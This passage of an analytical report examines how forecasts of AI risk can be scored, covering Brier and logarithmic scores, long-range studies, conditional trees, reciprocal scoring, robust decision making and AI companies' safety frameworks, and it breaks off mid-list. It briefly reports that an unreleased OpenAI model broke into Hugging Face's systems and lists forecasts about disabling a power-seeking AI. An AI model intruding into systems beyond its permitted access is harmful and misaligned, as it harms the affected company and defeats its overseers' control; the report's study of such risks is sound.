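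Forecasters' accuracy was again only weakly related to how worried they were. The 15 people who best predicted the trial gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, against 0.3% for the whole group. That difference is small compared with the disagreement within the group, where the middle half of estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%. After learning the results, 26 people lowered their estimates, nine raised them and 30 did not change them.

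### Other harms

The 2025 survey's few questions about danger concerned OpenAI's ratings of its own models. The median participant gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. Those forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge the forecasters by, and a company's rating measures what a model might enable, which is still closer to capability than to harm.

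Forecasts of large-scale harm from AI have almost no track record, and none of the following has resolved. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert on the panel gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and the superforecasters gave 70%. Experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030 and 10% if it is rapid.

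Even the panel's shorter-term forecasts are awkward to score. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because the company had already released the models.

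The panel also forecast losses from online crime. Americans reported nearly $21 billion of these losses to the FBI in 2025. The median expert expected $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow until 2030, and $31 billion if it is rapid. The FBI will publish the 2026 total long before 2030, but nobody will know until then which forecast to score, because each depends on how fast AI progresses up to 2030.

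## AI risks that cannot be scored before the decision is due

People who forecast online crime will eventually get a score, because the FBI publishes a new total every year. A funder that wants to prevent an AI catastrophe has no comparable figure to check forecasts against. The events it fears are rare and may be decades away, and their probability depends on what people do in the meantime. If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

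### Too few events to learn from

A $10 million safeguard against a $1 billion loss is worth buying if the probability of the loss is above 1%. Suppose one forecaster says 2% and another says 0.5%, and the funder wants to use their records to decide which of them to believe. If y is 1 when an event happens and 0 when it does not, the Brier penalty for saying 0.5% minus the penalty for saying 2% is

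(0.005 − y)² − (0.02 − y)² = 0.03y − 0.000375

Each time the event fails to happen, the forecaster who says 0.5% does very slightly better. Each time it happens, the one who says 2% does much better. If the true rate is 2%, the difference averages 0.000225 in favour of the 2% forecaster, but its standard deviation from one question to the next is 0.0042. For the average difference to reach two standard errors, a common standard of evidence, the funder needs

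n = (2 × 0.0042 / 0.000225)² ≈ 1,400

independent settled questions, about 28 of which would be disasters. The logarithmic score separates the two forecasters sooner, after about 930 questions. A funder willing to accept weaker evidence could stop after about 230, but the scores would still favour the wrong forecaster roughly one time in six.

The questions also have to be independent, which is hard to arrange for AI. Asking about the same kind of accident in many countries adds little if those countries all use the same models. When every pair of outcomes has a correlation of ρ, n questions give only as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, which never exceeds 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.01, a million questions give less information than 100 independent ones.

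Larger disagreements between forecasters take less evidence to settle. If the true rate is 2%, about 30 independent questions are enough to tell a forecaster who says 2% from one who says 12%. Scoring can therefore help with minor AI accidents, if they happen often enough. Nobody will observe 30 separate situations that could lead to an AI catastrophe in time to use the results. Someone who forecasts minor accidents well also may not understand catastrophes.

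Forecasting records on catastrophic risk are also biased towards optimists. If the risk of a catastrophe is 2% a year, there is a 60% chance that none happens in 25 years. In that case, a forecaster who said 0.5% every year will score better than one who said 2%, and one who said zero will score best. For extinction, whoever said zero will have the best score in any record that people survive to read, however high the risk was.

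A warning that works can also worsen a forecaster's score, as with Google's hiring goal. An organisation could instead ask how likely the outcome is if nobody acts, but once it acts, nobody can score that forecast.

### What old long-range forecasts can teach

A funder might still trust long-range forecasts of AI risk if forecasters had done well over long periods on other subjects. Muehlhauser looked for evidence of this in forecasts made at least ten years ahead and commissioned a follow-up to one of the more transparent earlier studies, but he learned little from either.

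Many of the forecasts were vague. One from 1964 was that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Others were precise but hard to check. A 1967 forecast was that about 232 million Americans would be aged 14 or over by 2000, but the two sources for the true figure gave different numbers, and one of them covered only people aged 15 or over.

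The forecasters rarly said how confident they were, and there was usually no simple rule to compare their forecasts with. They often had little reason to try hard, since few exercises had a plan for checking the results. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the best-known exercises ever checked them. Hardly any of the studies could show why some forecasts were better than others. He also doubted that even a good study would tell a grantmaker much, because the factors that matter most to a grant are often nearly impossible to state precisely.

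Muehlhauser also encouraged Tetlock to return to some forecasts from 1988 and 1997, the last of which came due in 2022. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. The table gives Brier scores for specialists in each subject, other well-educated forecasters, and two simple rules.

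| Subject and time span | Share of events that happened | Specialists | Others | Always forecasting the true base rate | Always forecasting no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
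| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

Forecasts became less accurate with time but still beat both rules after 25 years, even though nobody could have known the base rates in advance. The nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that declared themselves nuclear powers within 25 years, and 9% to those that did not. Other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. Expertise made no difference in forecasts about borders.

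This shows that some long-range forecasting is possible, but the evidence is thin. All the successes on nuclear weapons involved India, Pakistan or North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, and they attribute the forecasters' success to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". AI has been changing much faster than national borders.

The study also could not test small probabilities. Forecasters had to answer in steps of ten percentage points and round anything below 5% to zero, so someone who believed 0.5% and someone who believed 2% would have given the same answer. Zero made up 65% of their answers.

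### The risk of nuclear war

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, an event that resembles an AI catastrophe more closely because it had not happened since 1945. Specialists in nuclear proliferation gave it 5% within ten years and 11% within 25, while the other forecasters gave it 13% and 18%. No such attack occurred, so the specialists scored better. But the two groups gave almost the same estimates for longer periods, about 30% within 50 years and 40% within 100, so knowing which group had the better record would not have helped a funder choose between them.

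Tetlock and colleagues calculated how the scores would have changed if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007. The specialists' Brier score would have been 0.85 and the other forecasters' 0.73, so a single event would have reversed the ranking. They recommend the logarithmic score for catastrophes. Its harsher penalties give forecasters more reason to take small risks seriously, but only if they expect someone to survive to score the forecasts.

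Forecasters who considered nuclear deterrence fragile gave much higher probabilities of war over the next century. The correlation between belief in deterrence's robustness and the forecast probability was −0.77. Forecasts of AI catastrophe may likewise differ mainly because forecasters hold different general theories about how advanced AI will behave, which scores on near-term questions hardly test.

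One check on long-range forecasts requires no waiting. If the risk in each period is f and stays constant, the risk over T periods is

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

If the yearly risk stays constant, a 10% risk over five years implies a 41% risk over 25 years. Most forecasters in the study who gave 10% or more for the first five years raised their later estimates by less than this. Someone who puts the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% until 2100, but the total at 5%, has made a mistake, because the total should be more than 50%. They could defend the lower figure by saying that they expect the risk to fall, and a funder could then ask them why.

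### Early indicators

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction by 2100 in time to inform a decision due now, but forecasters can predict earlier events that should change it. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested a way to find such events. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and related risks and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Interviewees first estimated the chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. They then named plausible earlier events that would greatly change their estimate, and said what the new estimate would be. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with exact rules for settling them.

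A conditional tree splits the future into branches at each event, with a separate estimate of extinction on each branch. The researchers rated each question by the share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that its answer would remove on average. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction at 2% and the chance of a particular event at 10%. They would raise their extinction estimate to 8% if the event happened and lower it to 1.3% if it didn't. Learning whether it happened would remove about 6.6% of their uncertainty on average. For an event that would raise the estimate to 50% but has only a 0.1% chance of happening, the figure is about 1.3%.

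Eight superforecasters and 11 experts rated the most promising questions. The superforecasters were sceptical about the risk of extinction, while the experts were worried about it.

| Indicator | Date | Uncertainty removed, superforecasters | Uncertainty removed, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of banking, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
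| Developers have to disable or destroy an AI that seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| AI makes it feasible to create a pathogen that could cause extinction | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| Nobody has built a general AI that reliably does what people intend | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |

McCaslin and colleagues also asked the superforecasters to rate popular questions about AI from public forecasting platforms. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms. This suggests that asking experts what would change their minds produces better questions than letting platform users choose them, since users may prefer questions that are fun to forecast.

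The comparison is somewhat biased towards the new method because the same superforecasters had helped to select the questions they later rated. The selection was also unreliable because forecasters spent only about a minute on each question. The question about large-scale deaths was rejected at that stage but later received the highest rating. With so few raters, one person's strong opinion could raise a question's average a lot, as happened with the question about people losing access to banking and voting.

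Even good indicators may come too late to inform a decision. The experts thought questions due in 2030 would remove an average of 0.63% of their uncertainty, compared with 5.9% for questions due between 2050 and 2070. A funder that has to decide this year would be doing so decades before most of the evidence the experts consider important is available.

The two groups also wanted different evidence. Superforecasters were influenced more by concrete harm, while experts also cared about whether anyone had learned to make advanced AI behave as intended. McCaslin and colleagues saw a similar difference in a related project, in which 22 people who disagreed about the danger worked together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes that project. A funder who tracks only the sceptics' indicators, or only those of people worried about AI,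 may therefore find that the results do little to change the other side's minds.

A more basic problem is that settling an indicator tests only part of the forecast. If AI systems shut large numbers of people out of banking by 2030, we can score the probability forecasters gave to that event, but not their claim that it makes extinction three times as likely. Forecasters may not even change their estimates as they predicted they would. In the surveys on biological risk, experts said the danger would rise fivefold if AI passed a virology test, but after AI had passed, a later panel gave about the same risk as before.

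Many people also find conditional forecasts confusing. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction at 1%, gives an indicator a 20% chance of occurring, and says that it would raise the chance of extinction to 10%. The last two figures imply at least a 2% chance of extinction, which contradicts the 1%. The superforecasters often made this kind of mistake at first, and the survey software asked them to correct it. McCaslin and colleagues say there is little evidence on whether conditional forecasts are accurate.

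They suggest asking participants for new estimates once the 2030 questions settle. This would show whether participants change their minds as they said they would, but not whether they were right to. Anyone can now forecast four of the indicators and their links to extinction in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series due to end on 1 July 2100.

### Scoring forecasters against one another

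Another approach scores forecasts against other people's forecasts instead of the missing outcome. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide forecasters with good records into two groups and pay each person for how closely they predict the other group's median forecast. The organisers can calculate the score at once, even for a question about the year 2100. If everyone expects the other group to research the question carefully and answer honestly, the best way to predict its answer is to do the same.

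Suppose three people will win a prize if they all give the same answer when asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all say zero and win without doing any work. Karger and colleagues show that careful research becomes the only stable strategy if everyone knows that at least one person will do it, and if they expect everyone who does it to reach the same answer. The second assumption is doubtful for AI risk, since people who have studied the subject for years reach very different answers.

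The method did well in a randomised experiment in June 2021. Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people ten questions on topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices at the end of the month. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, and a second for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters. A third group was told that prizes would be drawn at random. The median accuracy score, where lower is better, was −0.53 for the first group, −0.52 for the second and −0.34 for the third. On a broader measure that included people's ranges of uncertainty, the second group did slightly worse than the first but better than the third.

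The experiment also supports part of the first premise, because people made better forecasts when they expected to be scored. But those questions resolved within a month, and the superforecasters had little reason to be systematically wrong about them. On questions about extinction from AI, people can predict the superforecasters' answer without agreeing with it. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median expert gave 3%. An expert who believed 3% but was scored on how closely they matched the superforecasters would score best by writing 0.38%.

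The method also discourages people from using information that others lack. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams will usually find whatever one person finds. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of discovering a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. That argument holds for an obscure news article. But each outsider might have only a 0.1% chance of discovering an unpublished test result inside an AI company. The whole team would then miss it 95% of the time, so an employee who knew the result would score better by ignoring it.

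In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) propose using the same approach to judge which questions, explanations and policies are best. They argue that even modest improvements in foresight over one to five years would save an enormous number of lives in expectation. That benefit depends on forecasters being right, and their agreement with other good forecasters is only indirect evidence that they are. The method seems most useful for getting people to work hard on a question that nobody can settle, and for checking whether each side understands what the other believes.

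### Forecasting the effects of a policy

A funder or government usually wants to know how much a policy would reduce a risk. Karger and colleagues warn against estimating this by asking for the probability of disaster with the policy and without it, then comparing the two. For example, governments were more likely to require masks where COVID-19 was severe, so a forecaster who believed that masks save lives could still honestly expect more deaths with a mask rule than without one.

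The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose AI is equally likely to be very dangerous, with a 10% chance of catastrophe, or fairly safe, with a 1% chance. A licensing law would halve the risk in either case. The government would pass the law 80% of the time if AI were very dangerous, because there would be alarming accidents, and 20% of the time if it were fairly safe. The correct conditional forecasts are then

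- with the law: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 0.5% = 4.1%
- without the law: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%

The law appears to increase the danger by almost half. To avoid this error, Karger and colleagues ask forecasters to suppose that the government adopts the policy immediately and nothing else changes in the short run. In this example, the forecasts would then be 2.75% with the law and 5.5% without it, correctly showing that the law halves the risk. They also point out that the forecast without the policy should rule out its later adoption, or the comparison will understate the policy's effect.

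Two teams of about a dozen forecasters tried reciprocal scoring in the summer of 2020. They estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under each of 13 policies or combinations of policies, such as closing schools or offering a $20 billion prize for a vaccine. The teams worked separately but ranked the policies' effects on deaths in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Both expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to prevent the most deaths, over 40,000 in 2020.

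The forecasters agreed with one another but were not accurate. Their central forecast for 2020 with no new policy was 280,000 deaths, and just under 379,000 people died. The error of about 99,000 was more than twice the effect they expected from the best policy. They might still have been right about which policies would help most, since a forecaster can misjudge the size of an epidemic but understand what slows it. Later studies also found that banning only large gatherings would do little, but gave weaker support to stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy.

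Reciprocal scoring did not make everyone report honestly. Seven of the 19 people who answered a follow-up survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though they put the typical difference at only about 15%.

Forecasts of a policy's effects remain hard to score because nobody sees the results of the rejected policy. Researchers can check them with an experiment that compares people who receive a policy with people who do not, as Vivalt did with economic programmes. A funder could do the same for small AI safety measures, such as a training course for engineers, but not for a treaty or a worldwide pause in AI development.

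### Choosing policies that work in many futures

Some analysts would stop trying to find the right probability. When experts disagree as deeply as they do about AI, acting on one group's estimate can lead to disaster if that group is wrong, and averaging the estimates may produce a number that nobody believes. Robust decision making, a method developed at RAND, starts with the available policies instead. Analysts model how each policy performs under many assumptions, look for the conditions in which it fails badly, and try to improve it. They then look for a policy that does tolerably well across most of the futures they considered.

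This can lead to a different choice. For example, suppose a government has three options, and the numbers stand for the overall benefit to society.

| Policy | AI proves manageable | AI proves dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 100 | −300 | 340 |
| Incident reports and a power to pause development | 90 | 0 | 40 |
| Strict licensing | 50 | 40 | 50 |

Regret is the difference between a policy's result and the best result available in the same future. If AI proves dangerous, having no rules gives −300 and licensing, the best policy in that future, gives 40, so the regret of having no rules is 340. Reporting with a power to pause is not the best policy in either future, but its largest regret is the smallest of the three, so a decision-maker using one common version of the robust approach would choose it.

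The government did not need a probability to make this choice, but the choice still makes sense only for some probabilities. If p is the chance that AI proves dangerous, the expected benefits are

- no new rules: 100 − 400p
- reporting and a power to pause: 90 − 90p
- strict licensing: 50 − 10p

Reporting is best when p, the probability of danger, is between about 3.2% and 50%. Someone confident that p is 1% should prefer no rules, and someone confident that it is 60% should prefer licensing. Critics conclude that the robust approach relies on probabilities that are neither stated nor defended.

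The choice of futures can have the same effect. Suppose an analyst adds a third future, in which a hostile state steals the incident reports and uses them to build weapons. Having no rules would score 80 in that future, reporting −50 and licensing 30. The largest regret from reporting rises to 130, so strict licensing now looks best, even if the theft is extremely unlikely. The analyst has to leave some futures out, because every policy would look terrible in some imaginable case. But leaving one out because it is far-fetched requires a judgement about its probability. Counting the futures in which a policy succeeds also involves an assumption about probability, because it treats each future as equally likely.

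This is a good objection to the claim that the method avoids probabilities altogether, but a weaker one to the claim that people who disagree about probabilities can still agree on a policy. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 12%. Choosing reporting over no rules loses 3.4 units of expected benefit if p is 2.13% and gains 27.2 if p is 12%. The superforecasters might accept that small loss as insurance against being wrong. The analysis also makes the disagreement more manageable, because the two sides only have to decide whether the chance is above 3.2% and how much a mistake in either direction would matter.

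But the payoffs are as uncertain as the probabilities. If the power to pause failed in an emergency, the payoff from reporting when AI proved dangerous would be −200 instead of 0. Reporting's largest regret would then be 240, and licensing would be the robust choice. A funder might therefore learn more by testing whether a pause would work than by commissioning another forecast of whether AI will prove dangerous.

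### Adding scored forecasts to scenarios

Scenarios and scored forecasts can also support each other. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition*, scenario planning can leave people with so many possibilities that they struggle to act, while forecasts become less accurate over longer periods. It recommends Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock's idea of writing groups of short-range forecasting questions whose answers show early on which scenario is becoming more likely.

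In the example, the government could begin with reporting and a power to pause, then agree in advance on what evidence would justify licensing. Suppose it currently puts the danger at 10%. If an indicator raised that estimate to 30%, it might remove a lot of uncertainty, but the government should keep the same policy. If an indicator raised it to 60%, the government should introduce licensing. McCaslin and colleagues' ratings do not make this distinction because they measure how much an event would change people's beliefs, not whether it would change a decision.

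Both sides could forecast the chosen indicators, and their scores would show who had understood the near-term evidence better. The scores would not measure the risk of catastrophe, but they could help the government decide whose warnings to check first. An unexpected result would also give the government a reason to review its policy.

The indicators also have to appear early enough to act on. If licensing takes two years to set up, a sign that appears six months before the danger is too late. The government would have to start work based on a forecast that the sign will appear, and decide beforehand how high the forecast probability must be to justify starting.

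## Forecasts in the safety decisions of AI companies and governments

AI companies have the same problem with lead time as a government preparing a licensing law. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid, its developer needs safeguards before releasing it, and sometimes before finishing its training. Safeguards take months to build, so the developer has to judge how soon its models will have the dangerous capability, even if it never records that judgement.

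### When to start work on safeguards

Suppose a set of safeguards takes six months to build, and the company will pause its work if the capability arrives first. Putting off the start by a month saves $2 million. But if the capability arrives before the safeguards are ready, the delay makes the pause about a month longer, which costs $40 million. The company should start once

P(capability arrives within six months) > 2/40 = 5%

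A median date doesn't help much with this decision. A forecaster whose median is two years away may still see a 10% chance of the capability arriving within six months, which is enough to justify starting now. If the company would release the model unprotected instead of pausing, the possible loss is larger, so an even smaller chance would be enough.

Anthropic at first used a safety margin instead of a date. Under its original 2023 policy, described in GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it would pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The policy included a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", a measure that counts both extra computing power and better algorithms. How long the buffer lasts depends on the speed of progress. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a sixfold increase takes ln 6 / ln 9 = 0.82 years, or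 about ten months. If it grows 81-fold a year, which Anthropic would call double the rate of progress, the buffer lasts about five months.

Someone also has to predict what a model with six times the effective compute will be able to do. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions" (log of policy changes, Anthropic 2026). It had relied on rough predictions, and it warned that it might later need quantitative ones. The version of the policy adopted that month called only for informal estimates of how further progress would affect a model's capabilities.

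### The companies' own frameworks

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in July 2026, does not require anyone to estimate when a model will reach a dangerous capability. Anthropic instead publishes a roadmap of safety goals and reports whether it has met them. In April 2026 it announced that it had met two, by launching ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. These goals describe work that Anthropic can choose to do and have no probabilities attached, so meeting them does not show that the company can predict its models' capabilities.

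One of Anthropic's commitments depends on a forecast. If it has built, or is about to build, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment does not apply if Anthropic thinks a competitor is close behind. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decisions on risk and deployment, so the people forecasting competitors' progress may also be the people who would have to accept the delay. Anthropic could check their judgement with little effort by having them forecast competitors' releases and test results, many of which can be scored within months.

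Under the policy, Anthropic also uses its regular risk reports to review whether certain decisions to use new models internally still look reasonable given what it has since learned. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not how well its decisions turned out. This is process accountability, which produced less accurate combined forecasts than outcome accountability in the Good Judgment Project's experiment.

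Forecasts have a more explicit role in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI sets two danger levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development too. Predictions matter at three points:

- OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding.
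- If its forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk during development, it tests a version before training is complete.
- It treats models that it forecasts will reach the Critical level with the same extreme caution as models that have already reached it.

The framework doesn't define "likely" or name anyone to make the forecasts. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews test results and recommends what to do, and top management decides. It is also unclear how the staff who do the underlying work are now organised. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI insists that the team remains.

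Google DeepMind updated its Frontier Safety Framework to version 3.0 in September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). None of the three companies seems to have published a scored forecast of when its models would reach a dangerous capability.

### Three expectations that can be checked

OpenAI has, however, published some expectations about its own models.

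| Expectation | Published | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Coming models could reach High for biological risk | June 2025 | OpenAI rated ChatGPT Agent High in July 2025 |
| Each new model could reach High for cybersecurity | December 2025 | OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, and then Astra Critical on 1 September 2026 |
| OpenAI would update its framework again before any model reached Critical | April 2025 | OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August 2026, after finding that Astra might be Critical |

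The first two warnings proved right. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) shows that evidence supported the second, since OpenAI's best score on a hacking exercise had risen from 27% to 76% in about three months. But nobody can give the warnings a Brier score, because "could reach" fits both a 30% forecast, which would have received a penalty of 0.49, and a 90% forecast, which would have received 0.01. Outsiders who gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its cybersecurity rating in 2025 took a greater risk of being wrong.

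OpenAI also settles these questions itself, and it leans towards caution. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the company has treated some models as crossing a capability threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. This is sensible for safety, but it makes a forecast that OpenAI will rate a model High more likely to come true, even if the model lacks the capability.

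The third expectation seems to have failed. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in its then-unreleased model, Astra. Eleven days later, it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

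OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It did so partly because of test results for Astra and partly because a different unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was therefore responding to things it had already observed. Its new monitoring system used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitored. An earlier forecast might have shortened the pause, but only if managers had been willing to act on it by paying for safeguards.

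### The European Code's timeline estimates

The clearest requirement to forecast comes from the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which developers of the most advanced models can voluntarily sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign must write a safety framework that divides serious risks into tiers. For each of these risks, they must estimate when they will first have a model in a higher tier than their models have reached so far. The estimates can be ranges of dates or probability distributions. Companies must justify them and state their assumptions and uncertainties, and may draw on surveys, combined forecasts, or estimates made with other companies.

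A company needs to forecast when it will reach the next tier so that it can decide when to start work on safeguards, but a range of dates is a poor way to express that forecast. A company that writes "2027 to 2029" has not said how likely it thinks 2026 is. If it instead gave a probability for each year, readers would know this and others could score the forecast. For example, if one company gives a 10% chance of reaching the next tier in 2026, another gives 40%, and both reach it that year, their logarithmic penalties are 2.30 and 0.92.

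The Code's rules on writing, reviewing and updating a framework do not require anyone to compare these estimates with what happened. A company must review its framework at least once a year, consider whether it suits the company's current models and those it expects over the next 12 months, and report any failures to follow it. A company could reach a tier two years earlier than it predicted, replace the old estimate with a new one, and still meet these requirements.

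The EU's AI Office could make the comparison itself. Companies must give it access to the unredacted framework, and to each update, within five business days of confirming it. They must also record how and why they changed the framework. If the office keeps the old versions, it will have a dated series of forecasts from every company that signed.

Whoever scores a company's forecasts would need to settle each one by the definitions in force when the company made it. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, and it says the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July revision, the threshold does not count as crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it enough to keep overall progress steady. A forecast from March might settle differently under the new definition, even if the forecaster had understood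 the technology perfectly.

The scores would accumulate slowly. The experts who led the drafting expected the strictest rules to cover between 5 and 15 companies. If ten companies each made estimates for four risks, the office would have 40 forecasts, but most of them would depend on the same general progress in AI. If the outcomes had a correlation of 0.3, the 40 forecasts would contain about as much information as three independent ones. The forecasts could still show whether companies as a group tend to expect dangerous capabilities later than they arrive, which would help a regulator decide how much warning to demand.

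The public can see much less. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public summary for the EU, defines three tiers each for cybersecurity, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but its descriptions of the tiers give no dates for reaching them. A format for including them was already available, because METR (2025) had published a template for such frameworks with a section for "estimated timelines to higher tiers". A company worried that its estimates would reveal its plans could publish them a year late, once most of their commercial value had gone, and readers could still score them.

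### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI had also set a goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. That month, it announced in *Research acceleration* that it had met the goal and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

A goal and a forecast can name the same event and date but mean different things. A forecast of 30% can be excellent even if the event never happens, whereas a company might set a goal with a 30% chance of success to make people work harder. New employees at Google may have confused the two. Because OpenAI's date was a goal, it doesn't show how likely the company thought success was, and meeting it is almost no evidence about the company's calibration.

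A company can also move money and staff towards a goal as the deadline approaches. That makes the company more likely to meet the goal, but it makes the result weaker evidence about how fast AI research is advancing in general.

It also matters that OpenAI judged the result itself. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that the system deserves to be called a research intern. Suppose also that OpenAI would announce success 95% of the time if the system deserves the name, and 50% of the time if it falls somewhat short. After the announcement, the outsider should raise their estimate to about 66%. If the announcement came from an independent judge who was just as likely to recognize a real success but would wrongly declare one only 10% of the time, the outsider should raise it to about 90%.

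OpenAI's safety framework contains a milestone similar to the "intern" goal, but the company has an incentive not to declare it reached. A model reaches High for self-improvement when its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Reaching High brings stricter security requirements, whereas reaching the "intern" goal brings favourable publicity, so a company might judge the same evidence strictly for High and generously for the "intern" goal. An outside panel could check for this by applying both definitions to the same evidence.

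The announcement still gives outsiders a little more reason to take OpenAI's next date seriously, because it had named this one in public and missing it would have been embarrassing. But someone preparing for automated AI research needs to know how likely OpenAI thinks it is by March 2028, and by earlier dates. OpenAI could publish those probabilities now, along with a test that someone outside the company would run.

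### Influence that outsiders cannot see

The Forecasting Research Institute says that its work has already affected such decisions. According to Josh Rosenberg, the institute has advised senior US national security officials and informed AI companies' decisions about their scaling policies, which link safeguards to capabilities. He says that most of the details are confidential, but mentions that officials took an interest in the institute's benchmark of AI forecasting, which had shown that AI might soon match the best human forecasters. Their interest does not establish that the benchmark changed any decision.

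One critic replied that influencing the companies' policies is no achievement, because the policies are poor or companies ignore them when profits are at stake. The critic also suspected that the institute had made the policies worse, because superforecasters in its 2022 tournament had thought extinction from AI very unlikely. Rosenberg answered that the work with companies had mostly concerned biological and cybersecurity risks, on which superforecasters and specialists tend to agree fairly closely.

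His answer weakens the second criticism, since a company can use a forecast about biological risk without accepting anyone's estimate of extinction. But the two groups could agree and both be wrong. Most participants in the institute's biological survey expected AI to take years to pass the virology test that it passed within months. A company that relied on their dates would have prepared too late, while one that relied on the survey's forecast of a fivefold rise in risk would have strengthened its safeguards as soon as a model passed.

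The first criticism has some independent support. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares companies' frameworks with the standards of other high-risk industries and gives them a median score of 18%. A framework that combined the best score any company achieved on each criterion would get 54%. The median score for how companies govern risk is 20%, and the best combination would get 75%. The frameworks had a lot of room for improvement, but they might have been even weaker without the institute's advice.

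Companies' explanations don't establish whether outside forecasts influenced their decisions. Anthropic gives reasons for many of the changes to its policy since 2023, but its changelog doesn't attribute any of them to an outside forecast. The institute may still have worked with other companies, or influenced a decision that never appeared in a policy.

These cases are also difficult to use as evidence for scoring. Rosenberg says decision-makers often find conditional forecasts the most helpful, such as forecasts of how much various safeguards would reduce the risk of AI-assisted hacking. Those are among the hardest forecasts to score. He has also been underwhelmed by how accurately typical experts and superforecasters predict AI's capabilities. If companies did change their policies on the institute's advice, they may have valued its careful questions and explanations more than any forecaster's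 record of accuracy.

To show that a forecast changed a decision, the company would need to disclose five things:

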